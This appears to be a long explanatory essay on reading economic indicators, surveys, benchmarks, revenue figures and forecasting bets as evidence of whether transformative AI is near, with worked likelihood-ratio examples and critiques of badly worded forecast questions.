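| Capital gets much cheaper | Only slowly, apart from computers | 2021 |
| Wage growth speeds up | No, it was slowing | 2021 |
| Statistics miss fast productivity growth | No sign of it in industries that use information technology | 2017 |

Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending toward goods that were getting cheaper. In data on 89 categories of American consumption since 1929, the categories with the fastest price declines slightly lost share. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but the direction of the shift fits Baumol's cost disease better than explosive growth.

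The two estimates of about a century are the weakest part of the work. They extrapolate in a straight line, but in the model capital's share rises faster as capital grows faster, so a line through the early years overestimates the time remaining. The data also predate generative AI. A commenter on the forum post accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity, but still gave it a meaningful probability because Nordhaus relied on a small amount of fairly short-term data and an opinionated model.

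### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, a page of twelve indicators, keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. Its team dropped the ratio of capital to output because Nordhaus expected it to rise, while they think it would eventually fall as each unit of capital produced ever more. They also dropped σ, which is hard to estimate regularly, and unmeasured productivity, which nobody publishes.

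To grade an indicator, the team fits a straight-line trend to its history, typically from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far and for how long it tends to stray from the line. The team then simulates thousands of paths after 2019 in which the indicator strays by similar amounts around a fixed level, the trend line's 2010 value, and compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the simulated values. An average at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence of transformation, one between the 80th and 95th as mild evidence, one at or below the 20th as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

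| Reading on July 1, 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
| Mild evidence | Ten-year real interest rate; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, output per hour, TFP and energy use; two measures of how much capital contributes along supply chains |

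The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) lists two indicators with strong evidence, three with mild evidence and seven with no evidence for May. One indicator moved up a grade.

Six of the twelve indicators reached at least "mild". If nothing had changed since 2010 and the indicators were independent, each would have a one-in-five chance of doing so, and we would expect two or three by chance. The indicators also overlap; software, for example, is part of two of the six.

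The bigger problem is that the baseline is fixed at its 2010 level. Suppose the capital share was 38 percent in 2010 and had been rising by half a point a year. At that pace, it reaches 46 percent in 2026. The simulated values center on 38, so if 95 percent of them are below 43, then 46 counts as strong evidence even though it only continues the old trend. The team did this on purpose because they regard a persistent trend as evidence in itself. Conversely, an indicator that was falling before 2019 has to climb back above its 2010 level before it counts.

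According to the team's own notes, the two strong readings, the capital share and the share of software and research, each continue a historical upward trend. The capital share was already rising when Nordhaus looked at it in 2017, and he inferred from the pace that a singularity was about a century away. These trends may be evidence that the economy is slowly becoming more automated, but they aren't evidence that generative AI changed anything, because they began before it.

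The mild readings have other explanations. Information equipment has only regained its early-2000s share of business equipment, and that peak didn't lead to a transformation. The share can also rise without any new output. If firms own $1,000 of equipment, including $200 of computers, and replace $50 of old trucks with $50 of servers, the computer share rises from 20 to 25 percent. If the servers earn only what the trucks earned, output is the same. Prices can also raise the share, because the measure values equipment at current cost. If the original $200 of computers becomes 10 percent more expensive, the share rises from 20 to 21.6 percent even if nobody buys any.

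Software's share of software and research capital depends partly on classification. Bontadini and colleagues note that American statisticians count software spending within research projects as research, while European ones count it as software. If the American agencies switched to the European rule, the indicator would jump even if spending didn't change.

The indicators that have moved mostly describe what the economy's capital consists of and who earns the income from it, while those that measure how much the economy produces have not moved. Reallocation alone could produce this pattern. So could the early part of a real transformation, but the output indicators would then have to move later. In the latest official figures, released after the July reading, output per hour grew 2.4 percent over the past year, close to the postwar average.

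The size of a change is more informative than the tracker's percentiles. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and labor's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Capital's share would then rise by almost 4 points a year, about eight times as fast as in Nordhaus's data, which would be obvious without a simulation. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a point to growth, and capital's share would probably drift much as it did before.

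### Capital's share along the whole supply chain

The two most unusual indicators on Stanford's list are network-adjusted capital shares. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product ends up paying for capital rather than labor, including at the suppliers and at their suppliers:

network-adjusted capital share = capital income in the industry per dollar of sales + sum over suppliers of (purchases from the supplier per dollar of sales × the supplier's network-adjusted capital share)

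Suppose a server costs $100. The server maker pays $10 to its workers, keeps $20 as income from its capital, and buys $70 of parts. If $45 of the $70 ultimately pays for capital at the suppliers, the network-adjusted capital share is 65 percent. At 100 percent, machines would make more machines with no human labor anywhere in the supply chain. Many models of explosive growth include this self-replicating loop.

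This measure is harder to distort than an ordinary capital share. If the server maker dismisses its workers and buys the same work from a staffing agency for $10, its own capital share jumps from 67 to 100 percent because it no longer has a payroll. The network-adjusted share stays at 65 percent because the $10 still pays for labor. Higher profits could still raise the network-adjusted share without any automation. For example, if a shortage lets chipmakers charge more, the extra profit counts as income from capital.

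The Stanford team tracks this share for electronics manufacturing and for the industry where it is highest. The electronics share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share is below its peak from earlier this century. If AI were close to removing labor from the production of computers, these two shares should have been among the first to move. But they don't detect automation that lowers costs without changing how income is divided.

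### Interest rates

Real interest rates are interest rates after inflation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a 2025 paper by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for the argument that expecting explosive growth would raise them. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. In the simplest textbook version:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption

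Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, expected growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 20 percent gives 21 percent. More productive machines also raise rates, because firms will pay more to borrow when the equipment they buy earns more.

Interest rates could rise years before AI-driven growth appears in GDP, and markets update them every trading day. They might also rise because of perceived danger from AI, since people who thought they might not survive the next decade would have less reason to save for it. A high rate could therefore reflect either expected growth or expected danger.

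The signal gets much weaker when investors are unsure. If they see a 90 percent chance that growth will be 2 percent a year for the next decade and a 10 percent chance that it will be 20 percent, the ten-year rate rises by only about 0.9 points with γ at 1. After a boom, people would be about six times richer and would put little value on a bond's payout, so the bond's price depends almost entirely on the ordinary case. With a higher γ, a small chance of a boom would raise the rate by an even smaller fraction of what a certain boom would.

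Ten-year government bond yields rose by about 1 percentage point over the past year, about as much as this example would produce. But Federal Reserve policy or borrowing for data centers could explain the rise instead, and that borrowing can raise rates even if the data centers never produce anything customers want. Stanford's indicator uses inflation-protected government bonds, which removes the effect of expected inflation but not of borrowing. In July, the team considered rates elevated but not decisively outside their historical range.

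Rates might also stay low even if transformation were close. If only a few traders expect it, they may not have enough money to move the price of government debt. Rates would also rise only if investors expected a share of the gains. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes rates down. In the survey by Korinek and colleagues, the median American adult's answers fit a scenario in which employment in cognitive work falls by 4 percent by 2030. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't expect an imminent boom in which they share, but weaker evidence about how close transformation is.

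### Income shares and the price of AI

Bontadini and colleagues propose watching two figures together, the income that AI capital earns relative to wages and the rental price of AI, which is what a firm pays to use a given amount of it for a given time. They combine them in one equation:

AI capital income ÷ labor income = constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

This is Nordhaus's question about σ in a form that economists can check against data. If AI's quality-adjusted price falls by 38.5 percent in a year, the decline that Bontadini and colleagues estimated, and wages don't change, then the ratio of wages to the price of AI is about 1.6 times what it was a year earlier.

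| σ between AI and labor | AI's income relative to wages |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls by 22% |
| 1 | Doesn't change |
| 1.5 | Rises by 28% |

In all three cases firms use more AI. When σ is 0.5, the extra use doesn't make up for the lower price, so AI earns less relative to workers. A forecaster who waits for AI's share of income to rise could therefore miss rapid growth in AI use. A rising share indicates that AI easily replaces labor only if nobody has reclassified other software as AI.

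Bontadini and colleagues estimated these elasticities for nine industries in twelve countries, mostly European, from data for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They put σ at 0.54 between capital of all kinds and labor, and at 0.39 between software and everything else. When they split capital into several kinds, every estimate stayed below 1. In a simulation based on these estimates, the price of computers, communications equipment and software falls by 10 percent a year, their share of costs shrinks to zero within 30 years, and labor's share rises.

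On these estimates, Nordhaus's condition for a singularity isn't met. Nordhaus read earlier work as showing an elasticity above 1 between information capital and other inputs, although more recent evidence for equipment pointed to less than 1 after 2000. But the new data end in 2019 and cover ordinary software, which can't do much of the work that AI can. Bontadini and colleagues warn that AI might change how firms combine tasks, which could raise the elasticity above 1 and reverse the result. Their estimates may also be too low because firms haven't finished reorganizing and official data leave out rented AI.

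In more recent data, the share of American business income going to digital capital has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly within the industries that make software. It has risen only modestly in the rest of the economy. When Bontadini and colleagues add cloud payments back to the industries that use the services, the rest of the economy looks noticeably more digital. However, they can't separate AI from ordinary cloud storage and computing, so the correction shows that firms are renting more technology, but not whether they are renting more AI.

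### Who uses AI, and for what

Adoption surveys are the most direct way to find out whether AI is spreading. The main one in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples about 1.2 million employers. The Bureau publishes results every two weeks, within a month of collecting them, but only 10 to 15 percent of the firms it contacts respond.

The measured share of firms using AI depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's survey asked whether a firm used AI "in the production of goods and services". The Bureau then changed this to "in any business function", and the share jumped from 10 to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. This jump could have happened without any firm changing its use of AI, but a forecaster unaware of the new wording would have read it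 as the fastest spread of AI on record.

Other sources differ even more, with estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent of firms. The 78 percent comes from a survey of executives that counted robots and self-driving vehicles as well as chatbots. Data from the payments company Ramp show that 48 percent of its customers were paying for AI in February 2026, but they aren't typical firms. Payment records miss free use, and surveys can miss AI built into other software if users don't notice it. Surveys of workers also disagree. *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, compares three of them. Two show use still growing, and only about a quarter of users say they use AI every day.

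Adoption is also a yes-or-no measure. A firm that writes one newsletter a month with a chatbot counts as much as one that has rebuilt its call center around AI, so it also matters what firms do with AI. In the Census survey that Bonney and colleagues analyzed, 66 percent of firms used AI mainly to help people with tasks, and only 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it. Both figures appear to be shares of AI-using firms, not of all firms. Goldschlag puts the share using AI mainly to help people at 44 percent, apparently from a different version of the study, and adds that 10 percent of AI-using firms replaced tasks and 11 percent created new ones. Among the few firms that reported any effect on employment, about half had added jobs.

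This is good evidence against widespread labor replacement by early 2026, but it's less reassuring about firms that use AI heavily. Bonney and colleagues also found that employment tended to be shrinking at firms that had invested in AI and deployed it in more of their functions. Helping workers and replacing them can also look the same from inside a firm. If ten lawyers with AI do the work of twelve, a manager can truthfully report that AI is helping the lawyers, even though the firm hires two fewer people.

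AI companies have better data on what people do with their products. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by work task and by whether the person hands over the task (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). In its first edition, in 2025, software development and writing made up about half of all use. In 36 percent of occupations, people were using AI for at least a quarter of the tasks.

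The index covers one company's users and mainly reports shares, which can fall while use grows. If Claude handles 50 million coding conversations and 50 million others in one year, then 80 million and 120 million in the next, coding falls from 50 to 40 percent of use even though it grew by 60 percent. Coding's share can also rise without anyone using more AI, if customers move their coding work to Claude from another company's model.

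Economists learn more from the index when they combine it with payroll records. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* groups American workers aged 22 to 25 by how people use Claude in their occupations. Their employment has fallen or grown more slowly where automation is more common, but there is no clear pattern for augmentation. This is consistent with AI replacing labor, and a related study using the same kind of records found that employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by 16 percent relative to other jobs. Goldschlag lists several contrary results. Two studies of job advertisements and career records found that the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT was released, and a third found that working from home predicts weaker early-career hiring better than AI does.

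The timing matters for any signal based on exposure, because the occupations in which people use AI most are also office jobs that boomed during the pandemic. A stronger test would link each firm's AI use to its hiring. Goldschlag proposes matching the Census Bureau's AI surveys to state payroll records, which cover nearly all employers and become available after about nine months.

### Can AI do paid work?

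Besides tracking what people choose to use AI for, researchers can follow its progress by giving it real jobs and counting how many it completes. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid human professionals to do, and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two other leading models.

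Reallocating budgets or relabeling spending can't change this score, because it doesn't depend on what anyone spends or calls AI. That makes it one of the cleanest signals of what AI can do. But it measures ability rather than output, and the effect on the economy may not be proportional to the score.

Suppose a client has 100 projects that a freelancer would do for $200 each. An AI attempt costs $10, and paying someone to check it costs $50. The client tries AI on every project and sends the failures to a freelancer.

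| AI's success rate | AI and checking | Freelancers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 2.5% | $6,000 | $19,500 | $25,500 |
| 21% | $6,000 | $15,800 | $21,800 |
| 41% | $6,000 | $11,800 | $17,800 |

In this example, AI saves money only when it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time. An eightfold improvement from 2.5 to 21 percent would not show up in the accounts, but the next doubling would cut the client's costs by 11 percent. The threshold is lower when checking is cheap, as with software that either runs or doesn't, and higher when mistakes are hard to spot.

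Soto and colleagues include a similar capability measure, METR's time horizon, in their list of public indicators. They caution that it covers only software and machine learning tasks and measures what is technically feasible, not whether firms would find it worth paying for. They expect signals to arrive in order: better and cheaper AI first, then investment and adoption, and finally productivity and employment. In July 2026 they judged that the economy was still in a buildout phase. They would change their minds if, among other signs, they saw a lasting shift in the labor market for exposed workers and a widening productivity gap between industries more and less exposed to AI.

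### Time and the order of work

Coyle and Poquiz argue that most existing statistics would miss how AI changes production, even if they counted every purchase correctly. Their example is the steam engine. Tables of what industries buy from each other would have shown factories using more engines and making more cotton cloth, but not work moving from cottages to factories. Measuring that shift would have required counting factories and the textile workers living in towns.

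AI could change work in ways that are just as hard to see. Suppose a newspaper lays off reporters and has its editors check articles drafted by AI. It might publish as many articles as before, or more, and the remaining jobs would be quite different despite having the same title. Employment statistics would only show fewer people in the category "journalists and newspaper editors", so it would be easy to conclude that the newspaper was shrinking.

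Coyle and Poquiz therefore propose collecting data on processes and time. Agencies could ask workers which tasks they do, how long each takes and which tools they use. They could also ask firms how long it takes to get from an order to a finished product. Many of the biggest past gains in productivity came from speed, as when steamships replaced sailing ships. Measuring time also requires no price index, because an hour is the same length every year, and renaming a program doesn't change how long the work takes.

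Early survey results suggest the time savings from generative AI are modest. Goldschlag cites a national survey from late 2024 in which it saved workers time equal to 1.4 percent of all working hours. If everyone used that time to produce more at their usual rate, output per hour would rise by about 1.4 percent, a one-time gain rather than faster growth every year. Workers may have overestimated the time they saved, and some of it may have gone into longer breaks, a benefit that GDP doesn't include.

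Saving time on one task also may not shorten the whole job by much. If AI cuts the drafting of a contract from five days to one but the client's lawyers still take twenty days to review it, the total falls 16 percent, from 25 days to 21. A survey covering only drafting would show a saving of 80 percent. Firms would need to record the time from start to finish, which few agencies ask about. Coyle and Poquiz suggest that technology companies could share some of this data, since their products already record when people begin and end tasks, but those records would cover only steps done on a screen.

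### What moves each indicator

The table shows whether each indicator would respond to reallocated spending, relabeled spending or new output, and how long the response takes to appear. This delay includes both the time AI takes to affect what a figure measures and the time it takes to publish the figure.

| Indicator | Budget reallocation | Relabeling | Genuine expansion | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
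| GDP growth | Little, if both uses are equally productive | No | Yes, except for free services | A month after each quarter, then revisions; may trail AI use by years |
| Output per hour | Little | No | Yes | Same as GDP |
| TFP growth | Little | No | Yes, but unrecorded investment can hide it at first | Up to a year or more; may trail AI use by years |
| Capital share of income | Yes, if money moves to firms that use little labor | No | Only if it replaces labor | Months |
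| Network-adjusted capital share | Somewhat | No | Only if whole supply chains need less labor | A year or more |
| Information equipment and software as shares of capital | Yes | Yes, if spending changes category | Yes, but they rise without it too | About a year |
| Electricity generation | Little | No | Yes, if the new output uses more power | Months |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Yes, through borrowing for data centers | No | Yes, if investors expect it | Daily; may lead growth by years |
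| AI income relative to wages, with AI's price | Yes | Yes | Up or down, depending on σ | A year or more |
| Census survey of AI use | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not in proportion | Under a month |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Yes, if users switch between AI companies | No | Only in the mix of tasks | Months |
| Remote Labor Index | No | No | No, it measures ability | When new models come out; may lead growth by years |
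| Time from start to finish | No | No | Yes, if people use the time saved | No regular statistics yet |

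## How much should each signal change a forecast?

An indicator that responds to new output can still be weak evidence, because output also grows in economies that AI isn't about to transform. A signal should change a forecast only if it would appear more often when transformative AI is near, say within ten years, than when it is not. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of the signal if transformative AI is near ÷ chance of the signal if it is not

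odds after the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20 percent belief means odds of 0.25. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the belief at 20 percent, and multiplying them by a ratio of 2 raises it to 33 percent.

Relabeling and budget reallocation push the likelihood ratio toward 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reported AI spending jumps by half in a year. Genuine expansion would cause such a jump 60 percent of the time if transformative AI were near and 20 percent of the time if it weren't. If nothing else could cause the jump, the ratio would be 3, and a 20 percent forecast would rise to 43 percent. If relabeling and reallocation would also independently cause the jump 70 percent of the time in either case, it would occur 88 percent of the time if transformative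 AI were near and 76 percent of the time if it weren't. The ratio would then be 1.16, and the forecast would rise only to 22 percent.

### What informed people expect

To estimate a likelihood ratio for GDP growth, a forecaster needs to know how fast the economy might grow with and without rapid progress in AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey with academic partners from October 2025 to February 2026.

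Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

| Scenario | Economists' average probability | Economists' median growth forecast, 2025–2029 |
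|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% a year |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.3% |
| Overall forecast | – | 2.5% |

The overall forecast is half a percentage point above the typical government or private forecast. For 2045–2049, the median forecasts in the rapid scenario range from 3.5 percent among economists to 5.3 percent among AI experts, and Karger and colleagues summarize the experts' view as around 4 percent. No group's median is close to the 20 or 30 percent in the strictest definitions of transformative AI. Economists most often explained this by noting that earlier technologies took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an aging population and shortages of energy and chips.

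The forecasts may be too cautious, because the survey prominently displayed past growth and respondents may have stayed close to it. The sample is also unusual, since only about 3 percent of the experts contacted finished the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports somewhat higher numbers from a later survey of a different panel, in June and July 2026. The median expert in that survey expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 percent.

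People's forecasts of AI's effect on growth can differ because they disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI will do to the economy. Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* and concluded that the disagreement was mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues concluded the opposite after splitting the variation in economists' forecasts for 2030 into four parts. Disagreement about growth within the same scenario contributed 16 percent of the variation, while disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed only 0.3 percent. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty, with about 79 percent from uncertainty about growth within a scenario and 5 percent from uncertainty about which scenario would happen.

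That last figure is tiny partly because these economists think the scenario would change growth little. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, the forecasts of an economist who gives it a 10 percent chance and another who gives it 30 percent differ by only 0.2 points. If it added 20 points, their forecasts would differ by 4 points. The result therefore describes disagreement among people who expect modest effects. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may have imagined different kinds of AI when they read the same scenario, which would look like a disagreement about economics.

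For an economist with these views, even a decisive test of AI's abilities should change a growth forecast only slightly, because learning for certain that the rapid scenario had arrived would raise the median forecast for 2025–2029 from 2.5 to 3.3 percent.

### A year of 4 percent growth

The study's forecasts can be used for a worked example, which is only illustrative. Suppose annual growth follows a bell curve centered on 4 percent if transformative AI is near, the long-run figure for the rapid scenario, and on 2 percent if it isn't, the figure for the slow one. Suppose the spread (standard deviation) is 1.5 points in both cases. For a year with growth of x percent:

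likelihood ratio = e^(((x − 2)² − (x − 4)²) ÷ (2 × 1.5²))

A full year of 4 percent growth has a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, which raises a 20 percent belief to 38 percent. A year at 3 percent has a ratio of 1 and leaves the belief at 20 percent. A year at 2 percent has a ratio of 0.41 and lowers it to 9 percent. Raising the forecast after a strong year is consistent only if a weak year would lower it.

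The result is sensitive to the assumptions. In the table, growth is always 4 percent.

| Center if near | Center if not near | Spread | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 1.5 points | 2.4 | 38% |
| 4% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 1.65 | 29% |
| 3.3% | 2% | 1.5 points | 2.2 | 35% |
| 4% | 2% | 2.5 points | 1.4 | 26% |

The second row uses the economists' overall forecast for the ordinary case, which is reasonable because they gave moderate progress almost half the probability. The third row uses forecasts for 2025–2029 in both cases. The last row probably has the most realistic noise level, because the spread of about 1.5 points in the economists' forecasts was for five-year averages, and single years vary more.

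All four rows assume that growth rises before or soon after transformative AI arrives. If Kokotajlo is right that the decisive events could come before growth rises, GDP might look ordinary until then. In *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), on the forecasting website Metaculus, the median forecast is that world GDP will first be 25 percent higher than in any earlier year about four years after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks). The forecasts vary widely, with the middle half running from 1.5 years before AGI to 15 years after.

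If growth would still look ordinary in half of the cases where transformative AI is near, the first row's ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.7, and a year of 4 percent growth raises a 20 percent probability that transformative AI is near to only 30 percent. A year of 2 percent growth is also less informative and lowers that probability only to 15 percent.

### Revenue that both sides expect to rise

AI companies' revenue growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because people expect revenue to rise whether or not they think transformative AI is near. Suppose revenue has a 99 percent chance of rising next year if transformative AI is near and a 95 percent chance if it isn't. Seeing it rise then gives a likelihood ratio of 1.04, which raises a 20 percent probability that transformative AI is near to 21 percent.

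The speed of growth can be more informative. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Growth usually slows as companies get bigger, so You and Bye treat each year without a slowdown as evidence that AI is on a different path from earlier technologies. If revenue has a 60 percent chance of tripling in a given year when transformative AI is near, and a 30 percent chance when it isn't, a tripling raises the probability that transformative AI is near from 20 to 33 percent.

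The 30 percent shouldn't be much lower, because ordinary technologies also have bursts of growth. You and Bye suggest that coding agents may have become good enough in late 2025 to cause a temporary burst, as ChatGPT's launch did. The combined figure also mixes the two companies' different accounting methods.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth. The unexpected revenue growth is evidence for transformative AI only if the people who expected transformative AI soon had given the actual growth a higher probability than the people who didn't.

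Forecasters should also check what period a growth rate was measured over. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Anthropic's "annualised 8,400%" revenue growth as evidence that AI is accelerating. That is an 85-fold increase in a year, or roughly a tripling every three months, and Anthropic's run rate did more than triple in the first quarter of 2026. But between the end of July and the end of October, it grew from $65 billion to $81 billion, a pace that would produce only a 2.4-fold increase in a year.

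### A pattern that is harder to fake

A combination of signals can be much stronger evidence than any one of them. The table uses invented probabilities for three signals that genuine expansion should produce together. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

| What happens | If transformative AI is near | If it isn't | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real output speeds up in some industries | 50% | 25% | 2.0 |
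| Those industries also use more AI | 90% | 80% | 1.1 |
| Real output elsewhere doesn't fall to match | 70% | 30% | 2.3 |
| All three | 32% | 6% | 5.3 |

Seeing all three signals raises a 20 percent probability to 57 percent. Rising AI use adds little, because it is likely either way. The signal in the third row adds the most, because industries often grow by taking customers or workers from others. The comparison has to use real output, because receipts can fall in an industry that AI makes more productive.

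The pattern requires all three signals, so its absence is weaker evidence than its presence and lowers the probability from 20 to 15 percent.

### Signals that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios in the table is legitimate only because each row takes the earlier rows into account:

ratio for two signals = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given that the first has appeared

A forecaster who ignores how signals depend on one another counts the same evidence more than once. Suppose a cloud company spends an extra $10 billion on data centers. Its capital spending rises, and so do its chip supplier's sales. When an AI company rents the machines, cloud revenue rises too. If the forecaster gives each of these three signals a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and multiplies them, the combined ratio is 3.4, which raises a 20 percent belief that transformative AI is near to 46 percent. But the chip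 sales would almost certainly have followed the spending whether or not transformative AI was near, and the cloud revenue probably would have too. The combined ratio is therefore close to 1.5, and the belief should rise only to about 27 percent.

Less similar signals can also share a cause. In the loop that You and Bye describe, better AI brings in revenue, revenue pays for computing, and computing makes better AI. Test scores and revenue therefore tend to rise together, so a forecaster who has already taken one into account should give the other less weight.

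The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used three measures to estimate when AI will be able to replace a leading AI company's programmers. The measures were the length of the coding tasks AI can do, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI company revenue. The three dates were similar, and Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, said the methods gave the same answer "independently". But all three feed into one model of how computing and AI research progress, and the same few people chose the numbers for each. The forecasters admit that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing. The agreement shows that the forecast doesn't depend much on which of the three measures they use, but an error in the shared model would affect all three dates.

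Shared causes matter just as much for predictions that several things will all happen. The writer Freddie deBoer offered a bet that 17 statements about a normal American economy would all be true in February 2029. On Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal*, a prediction market about the offer, traders gave five of the statements chances of 86, 85, 85, 78 and 71 percent. If the five were independent, the chance of all of them coming true would be 34 percent. If one event, such as rapid automation, would make them all fail, the chance could be as high as 71 percent.

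### Questions that relabeling can't settle

Many forecasters turn signals into bets or yes-or-no questions. A badly worded question can resolve "yes" because vendors renamed their products or because prices rose.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out one of the best-worded bets on the subject. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak, which must be at least a year old. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise. Moll and Ho staked $240,000 against $60,000, so the bet is attractive to them if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent and to the other side if it is above. Moll gives his reasons for doubt in Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). He says explosive growth would require automation to spread faster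 than ever before, AI to improve itself, people to keep buying what AI makes cheap, total demand to be high enough, and no major cyberattacks to destroy trust.

Relabeling and imports don't raise real GDP, so neither can settle this bet, and reallocating budgets could settle it only by moving money to much more productive uses. A rebound from a recession can't settle it either, because the bet measures from the previous peak. The bettors named the BEA series and agreed that later revisions wouldn't reopen a settled bet. The remaining weakness is the deflator, since BEA could start counting better AI models as much more output.

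*Explosive Growth Bet*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, describes two bets by Matthew Barnett that world GDP will rise 30 percent above its previous peak in a single year before 2043. Barnett's bet with Ted Sanders also pays out if energy use rises that much, which can be measured without a deflator. If a transformation used little extra energy, though, the bet would pay out only if the transformation showed up in GDP.

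*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet on whether world output will reach four times its 2024 level, or fall to half of it, by the end of 2044. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". This lets Caplan, who judges the bet, count production that the statistics miss, but he also has a stake in the result.

The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon, which became the Metaculus question *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year*, also uses a real, official series and a stated threshold. But productivity has grown so fast since 2019 that Brynjolfsson could win even if growth slowed to about 0.8 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

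Several questions have more basic flaws. Manifold's *Within how many years after AGI has been achieved* asks when nominal US GDP will double. With 5 percent inflation and ordinary real growth of 2 percent, that would take about ten years even without AI. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asks about annualized revenue, so a company could change the answer by changing how it records partners' sales.

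Metaculus also forecasts a 95 percent chance that companies' worldwide AI spending will reach $700 billion in 2029. Gartner's total for 2026 is already almost four times that amount, while Bontadini and colleagues' narrower count for 2025 is about a tenth of it, so the outcome may depend mostly on whose count is used.

*AI and Growth*, a Kent Clark Center poll, asks economists whether AI will cause a "substantial increase" in the growth of real income per person. Renaming spending can't change that measure, but two economists who expect the same growth could give opposite answers because they disagree about what counts as substantial.

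A stated baseline fixes this, provided that the question also gives its date. Luck notes that in February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time. Growth that would have beaten an earlier baseline might only match the new one. A better question would be:

*Between the last quarter of 2025 and the last quarter of 2029, will US real GDP grow by at least 5 percentage points more than CBO projected in February 2026, according to BEA's third estimate?*

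A question about data centers would have to subtract imports explicitly. It could ask whether investment in data centers, computers and communications equipment, minus imports of that equipment, will exceed its 2015–2022 trend by 1 percent of GDP in 2028. By Furman's estimates, the excess was about 0.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in data centers could still push the figure past 1 percent by displacing investment in offices and factories, so a second question should ask whether total private investment will rise as a share of GDP.
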